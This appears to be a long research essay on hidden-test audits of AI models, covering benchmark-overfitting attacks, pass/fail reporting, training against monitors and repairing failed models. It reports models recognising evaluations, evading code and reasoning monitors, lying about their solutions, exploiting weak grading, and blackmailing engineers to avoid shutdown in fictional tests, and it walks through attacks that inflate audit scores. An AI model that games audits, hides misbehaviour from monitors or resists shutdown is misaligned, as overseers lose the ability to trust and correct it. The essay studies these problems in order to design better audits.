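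Dwork and colleagues based a method called SparseValidate on the same observation. A researcher can ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden data, such as whether a model's accuracy is above some level. If nearly all the answers are as expected, a short list of the exceptions is enough to reconstruct every answer, so hundreds of answers can leak only a few bits of information.

An auditor that gives the score along with "fail" loses this protection, because the developer gets a different answer each time and can respond differently to each one.

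### An attack by majority vote

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that requires no skill at the task.

An attacker could answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. Each random answer sheet gets about 500 right, give or take 16. The attacker submits 100 such sheets and keeps those that scored above 500, which beat chance by about 13 answers on average. It then answers each question as the majority of the kept sheets did. The small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel, and the combined sheet gets about 570 right. On fresh questions, it would get about half right.

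The attacker can do better by reversing every answer on the discarded sheets, which makes them slightly better than chance too. The combined sheet then gets about 600 right. The attacker only needs to know whether each sheet beat 500, not its exact score. A hundred one-bit answers are enough to produce a gap of 10 points, compared with a ceiling of 18.6.

A real audit is harder to exploit. With a pass mark of 950, all the random sheets would fail and the attacker would learn nothing. To get a full bit from each verdict, a developer would need a model that already scored close to the pass mark, and would have to keep making small random changes to it. That would be an odd way to use an audit, but a developer that makes many minor adjustments to a borderline model and keeps the ones that pass is doing something similar, perhaps unintentionally.

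### Reporting only clear improvements

In Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, the organiser first chooses a step, say 5 points. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score, and the competitor can't tell whether the submission was a little better or much worse.

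With steps of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. A list of the submissions that raised the score and the levels it reached describes the whole exchange. The information leaked therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas exact scores leak more with every submission. The majority-vote attack also loses most of the answer sheets it could use, because only about five of 100 random sheets will set a new record, and fewer still will do so by a clear margin.

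Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scoring gave a badly inflated result, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of as many random submissions as the attack used. They also used the Ladder to re-rank 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, so honest competitors would have lost little.

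However, the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 5-point steps and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's count allows about 358 bits, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 bits in 1,000 exact scores. On a 1,000-item test, 358 bits can still allow an average gap of 35 points.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, demonstrated this weakness by simulating a medical prediction contest with 120 cases, about 40 of which were used to compute the leaderboard score. They shuffled the outcomes so that none of the 1,000 measurements could predict them. Their attacker submitted one model for each measurement and noted which was the last to improve the published score. It kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others, and repeated these steps. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard error had fallen to about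 0.4, but the error on new cases would have been about 1, which is no better than always guessing the average.

Replacing the score with a one-bit message would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker only needed to know which submission had set the record. Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead proposed blurring the published score by averaging it over random resamples of the hidden cases. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added random noise both to the published scores and to the decision whether to publish. This lowered the guaranteed limit on error from roughly 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^(0.4), where n is the number of test items. For a million items, that is a fall from 1 percentage point to 0.4, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hardt also found a new attack that seriously distorted the original Ladder's scores but had little effect on the noisy version.

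The reusable holdout, another method from Dwork and colleagues' work on holdout reuse, uses the tests developers run themselves. The developer measures a model on its own data, and the algorithm compares the result with the model's result on the hidden set. The developer receives a one-bit confirmation if the two agree, and the hidden-set result with noise added if they don't. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided the developer's own results aren't wrong too often. A developer with sound internal tests would mostly hear that its figures were right, and would use up very little of the hidden set.

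### One bit is enough for an attack

Gallego, whose experiments with program-writing models appear in the previous section, proves that, in general, the path-count bound for one-bit answers can be tightened by at most a constant factor. The upper bound uses the same path count, with k + 1 in place of k because it covers every model submitted along the way. The lower bound comes from an attack that inflates the score at the same rate, in proportion to √(k/n). A computer has checked the proofs, which assume two classical inequalities.

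The attack works on any test whose items fall into kinds that the model can recognise. Suppose the full pool of dangerous requests has equal numbers about chemistry and biology. The hidden set is a random sample from that pool, so it will contain slightly more of one than the other. The developer makes a version of its model that is stricter about chemistry and equally laxer about biology, and asks whether it scores higher than the ordinary version. If it does, the hidden set contains more chemistry. The developer repeats this for other pairs of topics, then builds a final model that is strict about the more common topic in each pair and lax about the other. The final model is no safer than the original over the full pool, because every gain comes with an equal loss, but it scores higher on the hidden set.

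With 48 items of 12 kinds, the attack takes six comparisons. Gallego's theorem guarantees an average gain of at least 3 points out of 100 in the most favourable case for the attacker, and in simulations the gain was about 14 points. The information-theoretic upper limit on the gain from six bits with 48 items is 21 points.

The attacker needs an auditor that will compare any two versions on request. A standard pass-or-fail audit instead compares one version with a fixed threshold. That shows the attacker which of two versions scores better only if the ordinary version is so close to the threshold that a small gain would change the result. The theorem therefore shows that one-bit answers aren't always harmless, but it doesn't show that a standard audit would leak this much.

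Gallego also applies the upper bound to the programming experiments, where each task had only three visible configurations. Over ten rounds, the bound allows scores to be inflated by more than the whole scoring range even with one bit per round, so it guarantees nothing. To certify the scores to within a tenth of the range, Gallego would have needed about 530 configurations with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received.

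Another theorem supports Gallego's advice to draw hidden settings from a very large range. When no single value is likely, a program that targets individual values can gain almost nothing. But a program can also sort values into broad bands, which makes the attack effective again. In one simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack using bands inflated the score about 47 times as much as one using single values.

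### Several criteria at once

An auditor that wants to be more helpful might report a result for each category of request. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how this extra detail affects a benchmark's reusability. It assumes that users may weight the criteria however they like, so a test has many possible rankings and winners. The evaluator only has to keep an accurate record of the best result so far under each weighting.

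With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of items needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. The Ladder works because new records are rare. With many rankings they are no longer rare, because a model that is mediocre overall may be the best under some weighting of the criteria. The number of items needed still grows with the square root even if the evaluator names only the approximate winner and gives no score.

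Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of language-model tests, using archived results and a version of the majority-vote attack. Each fake submission was a "router" that used a random rule to send each prompt to one of two existing models. After thousands of submissions, a final router sent each prompt to the model chosen by most of the rules that had done well. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. Under richer feedback, the attacker saw its score on each task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on one.

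| Benchmark | Gap, richer feedback | Gap, single score | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

The gaps are near the high end of the results, since 90% of the 250 trials had smaller ones. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial.

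These attacks took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any auditor of a frontier model would allow. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. For an audit with a handful of attempts, the useful finding is that the gaps roughly doubled when the attacker saw task-by-task results instead of a single score, even though the single-score attacker saw only new records. Allouah and Duchi did not test pass-or-fail reporting.

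### What ordinary reuse did

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, which began this line of research, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) pointed to Kaggle for "clear evidence" that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of its hidden data during a contest and uses another, untouched part for the final ranking. Competitors often complained that their scores fell in the final ranking.

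A larger study in 2019 was more reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site's first 15 years, highlights the contests where the two scores differed most and concludes that competitors can easily overfit the public one. Those are the worst cases, so the 2019 study is better evidence of what usually happens.

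Image recognition provided a second check. Researchers had reused the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures, for years. In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet (recounted in Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*). The most likely explanation is that the new pictures were slightly different and harder, rather than that the models had overfitted, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and improvements on the old pictures carried over to the new ones.

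Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the effect of reusing a test set. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each type of model, they tried 30 training settings and chose the best, once using separate validation data and once using the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 2.81 points, depending on the task and the type of model. When they chose settings on the test set for every type of model, the rankings barely changed. The 30 settings were random, and they warn that a search that learns from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

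Bertran and colleagues tested searches that do learn. They had AI research agents, running on Claude Opus, improve models on eight tasks. Some agents received exact validation scores, and others heard only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. The agents with one-bit answers did as well as the others or slightly better on fresh data. On the five classification tasks, their scores on the reused data differed from those on fresh data by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The guarantee for these runs counts possible histories in the same way. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, about 14 million histories are possible, so recording one takes 24 bits instead of 50. With 5,000 items, the 95% margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

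The agents with exact scores didn't overfit noticeably either, so the one-bit answers prevented very little overfitting in these runs. Overfitting appeared when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result on those items was more than 10% better than on fresh ones. In these experiments, access to the items combined with pressure to exploit them caused far more overfitting than exact scores did.

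Researchers have several explanations for why ordinary reuse of a test set causes so little overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly respond to clear improvements, and so follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Bertran and colleagues think that successful methods are simple. They found that a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments) was usually enough for a fresh agent to reproduce another agent's result, and a prompt that short can hold little information about the test set's quirks. Other researchers point out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so luck has less effect on which one scores best than it would if their mistakes were independent.

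This record is only partly reassuring about audits. Many of the studies test whether rankings hold up when test data is reused, but an audit compares a score with a pass mark. If reuse lifts every model by 2 points, the ranking stays the same while some models that should have failed now pass. Kaggle's competitors also have a strong reason not to overfit, since the prizes depend on data nobody has used before. A developer that needs a pass has that reason only if the auditor holds back a second test. Language models also offer many more things to adjust. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the best-scoring prompt on reused items could inflate the score and change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

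Some hidden test sets have also been used far more than any guarantee can cover. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC puzzles had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With 100 items, the information formula gives no guarantee after about 43 exact scores.

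### What the ceilings leave out

The formulas apply to items drawn independently from the pool, but real test sets are often less varied than their size suggests. If the 1,000 dangerous requests are 100 requests each worded in ten similar ways, and a model gets all ten wordings right or wrong together, the effective number of items is 100. The ceiling after ten verdicts is then 18.6 points rather than 5.9.

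The most important limit is that the score gap only compares the hidden items with fresh items of the same kind. If a developer knows that the audit consists of typed English requests and trains its model on such requests, the model may improve just as much on fresh ones. The score gap would then be zero, but the model might still give dangerous answers in Portuguese. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would have no score gap either, because it would recognise the fresh items too.

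## How much does a pass prove after earlier failures?

A pass after several failures can prove as much as a pass on the first try, or almost nothing, depending on what the developer did with the failed models, which a single-bit report doesn't show. If the developer discarded them and built new ones by unrelated methods, the failures don't count against the model that passed. If it altered a failed model until the verdict changed, the changes may have improved only the model's performance on the test.

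### Discarding, training and patching

Matt MacDermott explained the difference in March 2025 with an invented example. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum post about using tests in training, retells it. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals people intended it to have, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the model is aligned or misaligned. A misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to pass and stay misaligned.

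Suppose the developer uses the test only for validation, to accept or reject finished models. It picks an idea at random, trains a model, and discards the model if it fails. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the 18 passing models are aligned, so a pass raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. The developer needs 5.6 tries on average to get a pass.

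Now suppose the developer trains against the test, penalising the model whenever it fails. Training will probably make the small change that turns a misaligned model's fail into a pass. Nearly all 100 models then pass, but only 10 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to about 10%. MacDermott thought this outcome likely but not certain, since nobody can be sure how a penalty will affect training.

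A real developer might do something in between. Suppose it patches half of all failing models until they pass, without changing whether they are aligned, and discards the rest. Of the 100 models, 82 fail, and only one of those is aligned. Patching half of them adds 41 passes to the original 18, but on average only half an aligned model. Of the 59 models that now pass, an average of 9.5, or 16%, are aligned. Patching even one failure in ten would lower the figure from 50% to 35%.

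If the developer does discard its failures, a second test helps a lot. When two tests of the same quality make their mistakes independently, about 8 of the 10 aligned models pass both, but only about one of the 90 misaligned ones does. A model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs about 11 tries to get a model that passes both. Validation achieves very little in another case MacDermott gave, where only 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%.

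### "Fail" does not mean "start again"

Single-bit reporting makes it harder to train against an audit, because one verdict on 1,000 items provides very little information for training. But a developer told that its model failed can still keep the model and alter it.

A developer whose model fails has good reason to patch it, because patching is cheaper than training a new frontier model from scratch. In MacDermott's example, a developer that can afford three complete training runs has a 55% chance of failing all three times. An auditor that sees only the finished product may not know whether the developer patched a failed model or trained a new one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees during development, since tests of the final version miss too much. The paper is mainly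 about dangers that arise before release, but the same access would let an auditor see how the developer got a model to pass.

A developer can hide a fault from a test without targeting that test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They then tried to correct the misbehavior by training the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After training on all 10,000, a GPT-4o model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation. But when the researchers added instructions that set up a coding task, like those in the insecure-code training data, it misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions. A different set of benign training examples gave consistent results.

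The repair used general examples of good behaviour, which any developer could try after learning only that its model had failed. The repaired model would have passed an audit made up of the standard questions, even though the developer acted in good faith and knew nothing about the test items.

A pass after earlier failures is better evidence if the model was retrained on material unlike the test than if it was retrained on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix models that took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the result on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training material was quite different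 from the test.

In MacDermott's example, half of the newly trained models that pass are aligned, so patching is as good as discarding if half of the patched models are truly repaired. An auditor can't estimate that share without knowing how the developer made its repairs.

### When candidates fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that each new model has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. Other forum users objected that this is unrealistic. The same people usually think up all of a developer's methods, and the runs may differ only in a few settings. Perhaps none of the methods works if alignment is hard, and most of them work if it is easy. Each failure would then also lower the chance that the next model is aligned.

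Earlier failures can greatly reduce how much a pass proves. The table compares three situations. In each, a model that passes on the first try has a 50% chance of being aligned. In the first, the candidates are independent. In the second, there is a 20% chance that the developer's methods are sound. If they are, half of its models are aligned, and otherwise none are. In the third, there is a 10% chance that all the developer's models are aligned, and otherwise none are. In all three, the developer discards every failed model, and the test's errors are independent across models.

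| Failures before the first pass | Independent candidates | Methods sound or unsound | All aligned or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

In the last column, a pass after two failures is very weak evidence, even though the developer never trained against the test or patched a model. Since the average developer in the example needs more than five tries, passes that follow several failures would be common.

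A developer can use these failures to choose what to try next, even if the audit reports only pass or fail. If it records which method produced each failed model, it can drop the methods that keep failing and put its effort into the others.

### Between training and validating

MacDermott acknowledged that in real validation, developers use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones rather than searching at random, which is a weak form of training against the test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise treats the difference between validation and training as one of degree. (CoT stands for chain of thought, and a monitor is a tool that looks for signs of misbehaviour.) A developer might train against one monitor and hold back another for the final check. The final check is useful only insofar as it catches misbehaviour that the first monitor misses. If both monitors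 miss the same misbehaviour, the developer has in effect trained against both.

This can happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can put training pressure on behaviour they meant to keep for evaluation in many ways. For example, training on scenarios that superficially resemble the traps used in tests might make a model better at recognising those tests. An auditor's test items could lose value this way even if they stayed secret and the auditor reported only one bit.

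Training against a test isn't always a mistake, however. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9, or even. The first factor is the odds before the test, and the second is how many times as likely aligned models are to pass as misaligned ones. Training against the test usually lowers the second factor, because more misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the first by producing more aligned models. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, while aligned models became only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A passing model would then have a 57% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% under pure validation.

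Which effect is larger seems to depend on the test. The same post describes an experiment in which the research group FAR used lie detectors to help train models. With a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies, one training method produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time. Other changes also helped, such as keeping the model close to an honest starting version.

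In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to hide backdoors in code. When a single monitor watched either the code or the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to evade it. When both monitors were in use, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the monitor that read it. These results give developers some reason to train against strong and varied tests of their own. They also give outside auditors a reason to keep their tests separate, since a developer that has trained against every test has none left to check the result.

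### Selecting for deception

Even strict validation can favour models that are good at deception, as Apollo Research feared. In a variation on MacDermott's example, suppose that 5 of the 90 misaligned models recognise the test and always behave well in it, while 4 of the other 85 pass by luck. The test is as accurate as before, because 9 of the 90 still pass. But the deceptive models make up about 6% of the misaligned candidates and 56% of those that pass.

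A second test that the deceptive models also recognise makes the mix of passing models worse. About 8 aligned models pass both tests, along with all 5 deceptive ones and almost none of the others. A model that passes both has a 61% chance of being aligned, compared with 90% if the tests were independent, and nearly every misaligned model that passes both is deceptive. A third such test would lower the chance to 59%, because each test rejects a tenth of the remaining aligned models and none of the deceptive ones.

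Apollo Research hoped that broad and robust sets of tests would reduce the problem but thought that some selection would always remain. Based on the numbers above, using different kinds of tests seems to matter more than repeating similar ones. Another test helps only if it catches models that could pass the earlier tests by deception, for example by examining the models' internal activity or their behaviour in real use.

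A good score can be misleading, as a recent result shows. peralice, whose experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 appears earlier, also ran the model on a set of environments that tempt models to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. But in some runs that had looked like grading errors, the model had misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A pass-or-fail audit based only on those environments would have favored Fable 5.2.

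### Passing by luck

Besides failing to detect some problems, a test with a pass mark can give the wrong result by chance, which favours a developer that keeps trying. In the invented audit of 1,000 items, a model needs 950 right to pass. A model whose true score is 94% should fail, but on fresh items it will get 940 right on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and will reach 950 about one time in ten. If the auditor allows ten attempts with new items each time, the model has about a 65% chance of passing at least once.

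| True score | Chance of passing one attempt | Chance of passing at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 94% | 10% | 65% |
| 95% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 96% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The developer doesn't have to improve the model or learn anything about the items. It only has to resubmit.

Reusing the same items would stop a developer from passing by luck through repeated attempts, since an unchanged model would get roughly the same result each time. But the developer could then overfit to those items, within the limits set out in the previous section. The auditor therefore has to count attempts whether or not the items change.

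An auditor that knows how many attempts a developer has made can correct for them. Raising the pass mark from 950 to 957 out of 1,000 would bring the chance that a model with a true score of 94% passes within ten attempts back down to about 11%. However, a better model, with a true score of 96%, would pass its first attempt only 72% of the time instead of 95%. Using 4,000 items with the original 95% pass mark would be fairer but more expensive. The 94% model would then have about a 0.35% chance of passing a single attempt and a 3.5% chance of passing at least once in ten.

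The number of failures is also useful to anyone who relies on the result. If a developer submits the same model each time, a model with a true score of 94% is about 35 times as likely to fail twice and then pass as one with a true score of 96%. A customer or regulator that sees only the final pass can't tell these models apart. The developer already knows how many attempts it made, so publishing that number needn't weaken the protection that single-bit reporting provides.

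### Verdicts that are neither pass nor fail

Some audits end without a result that an auditor could honestly call a pass or a fail. In the case mentioned earlier, the outside evaluator Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, which seemed to recognise its tests. Anthropic included a joint account of the case in the model's February 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model.

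Apollo Research received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often expressed a belief that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. According to the account, Apollo's testing should not count as evidence "for or against" the model's alignment. The system card is dated 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first got access. The LessWrong post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis* complains that Anthropic treated this outcome as a "non-event".

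The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and reported seeing no attempts to sabotage safety research. It also warned that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, or wait until it was confident of not being caught, and that awareness of the tests might have changed its behaviour. If the institute could have reported only a pass or a fail, it would probably have had to report a pass and leave out the warning.

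Counting an inconclusive result as a pass can let a model through because it recognises the tests, while counting it as a fail gives the developer a reason to train the model to stop mentioning them. That would be dangerous because, as the institute's figures show, a model can mention tests less while getting better at recognising them. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

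Audits can also be inconclusive because the tests are too easy. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on mistakes it had seen and partly on information from Anthropic. In November, METR said it was uncertain but thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Reporting either judgement as a pass would have made it sound much firmer than it was.

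Other verdicts only compare a model with earlier ones. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.2's scheming was broadly comparable to that of recent models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that GPT-5.4's rates of deceptive behaviour were comparable to those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It later reported no evidence of substantially higher risk from GPT-5.5 than from baselines including GPT-5.4. Each finding may be correct, but small increases in risk could add up without any single comparison showing a substantial one. If the auditor reported each comparison only as a pass, readers would not know that the models had been compared with changing baselines rather than a fixed standard.

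## Can a developer repair a failure it is not shown?

A developer told only that its model failed can often fix the fault if its own tests reproduce it. Otherwise it has to guess, and checking each guess takes another audit. Research at Anthropic shows that training material can fix a failure without resembling the test that revealed it, but the researchers could see the failure they were trying to fix.

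### Finding one fault among 32

Suppose a model fails an audit because of exactly one of 32 equally likely faults, each of which the developer knows how to repair. A report that names the fault carries log₂ 32, or 5, bits, and the developer knows what to repair after one audit.

A developer that receives only verdicts has to locate the fault by testing repairs. It can repair 16 of the 32 possible faults and resubmit the model. If the model passes, the fault was one of those 16; otherwise, it is one of the rest. Each further audit can halve the list again, so the developer needs at least five audits to find the fault.

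The developer could instead repair all 32 candidates at once and pass without learning which one mattered. But training a model to be stricter in 31 areas where it was already safe would probably make it refuse many harmless requests. If the developer has to try the repairs one at a time, it may need up to 31 audits, and about 16 on average. The first verdict would provide only 0.2 bits of information, because the developer would expect a fail 31 times out of 32.

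When a model has two faults, pass/fail verdicts can mislead the developer as well as slow the repair. In the invented audit of 1,000 dangerous requests, suppose a model fails 60 items because it is weak on chemistry and another 60 because it is weak in Portuguese. It scores 880 and fails the audit. The developer repairs the chemistry fault completely, raising the score to 940, but the model still fails. An overall score would have shown the 60-point gain. With only the verdict, the developer may conclude that the repair was useless and undo it.

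A developer will never get a pass if it undoes each repair that fails to produce one, even after trying all 32 repairs. If it keeps its repairs, it will pass after 22 audits on average. No strategy can guarantee finding both faults in fewer than nine audits, because there are 496 possible pairs and eight pass-or-fail verdicts can distinguish only 256.

A pass can mislead the developer too. If each fault made the model fail only 30 items, the model would score 940, and repairing either fault would raise its score to 970. The model would then pass, and the developer would have no reason to look for the second fault.

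### Why helpful details are risky

A developer can use the same information to repair a model or to overfit it to the audit. If the developer learns that its model is weak on chemistry, it might find and fill a gap in the model's safety training. It might also train the model to refuse typed English requests that mention chemicals, which would raise the score just as well.

Measured in bits, naming the fault is no worse than letting the developer find it through verdicts. Five bits about a test of 1,000 items can raise the average score gap by at most 4.2 points, whether the developer gets them from one named fault or from five verdicts. Naming a large fault probably leaks much less than this limit allows. A model that handles only 58% of chemistry requests safely would do badly on almost any sample of 100, so a developer who hears that chemistry is weak learns very little about which requests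 are in the hidden test set.

The greater danger is that the developer learns which kinds of request the auditor covers, trains on those and neglects the rest. The score gap would not reveal this. Naming the weak subject gives away little more if the auditor has already published its list of subjects, but if the auditor has been testing Portuguese because developers don't expect it, they will expect it once it is named.

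### Repairs that do not resemble the test

A developer that could repair a model using material unlike the test items would lose little by not seeing them. *Teaching Claude Why* is the best evidence that this can work. In its fictional dilemmas, models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This only reduced the failure rate to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the AI reasoned openly about its ethics and values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on those reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

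Training the model to give ethical advice took only 3 million tokens to achieve the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

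They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but a large set of documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended principles they had been trained on beforehand.

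Training a model on cases that resemble a test can improve its result without fixing its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, on which Anthropic had used the newer methods. An auditor that ran only the blackmail test and reported only the verdict would have passed both models.

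These results don't show that a developer could have made the same repair after hearing only "fail". Kutasov and colleagues knew what the models had done, could read the models' stated reasons, and measured the effect of each variation. If an auditor had allowed misbehavior in at most 2% of runs and reported only verdicts, the versions that misbehaved in 15% and 3% of runs would both have failed, and the researchers would not have known that adding ethical reasoning had eliminated most of the misbehavior.

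They also needed the test to find the cause. Some part of training might have accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The evidence favoured the gap. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggested that the model was departing from the character it had learned in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the test let it act. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the model did not need to use them.

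A developer already has its own training data and could find such a gap by inspecting it. But the developer would have little reason to look there until it knew that the failure involved tools.

### How often does such training generalise?

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, however, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

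The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training material and reported the ones that worked best on one family of failures, mostly in small and medium-sized models. They say they don't fully understand why the methods work. Lindsey describes how such efforts usually turn out. A developer that trains its model broadly on good principles after an unexplained failure may therefore fix the fault, but it shouldn't assume it has. In the insecure-code experiments in the previous section, training on general examples of good behaviour stopped the fault from showing up in answers to the standard questions but didn't remove it.

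Diagnosis also depends on a record of what happened. Lindsey explains that investigations of misbehaviour often turn on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation influenced it. Anthropic's researchers can look for answers in the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't see. This access matters more as models write down less of their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

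These tools need an episode to examine, which a verdict doesn't provide. A developer that has logged the auditor's prompts has the episodes, but then the test items are no longer hidden from it.

### Repairing a model with scores alone

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came closer to the situation of a developer facing a hidden test. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it to a separate evaluator.

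The agents never saw the test items, but they got far more information than a pass or fail result. The evaluator reported an overall score and how much the model had improved on each of three to five benchmarks. With four benchmarks of 200 items each, that amounts to about 30 bits per submission, and more than 4,000 bits over 150 submissions. The agents also knew which benchmarks they were working on. All of these were public, so the underlying model could have seen some of the items in training. However, a second AI system checked the agents' code and rejected any method that used benchmark data.

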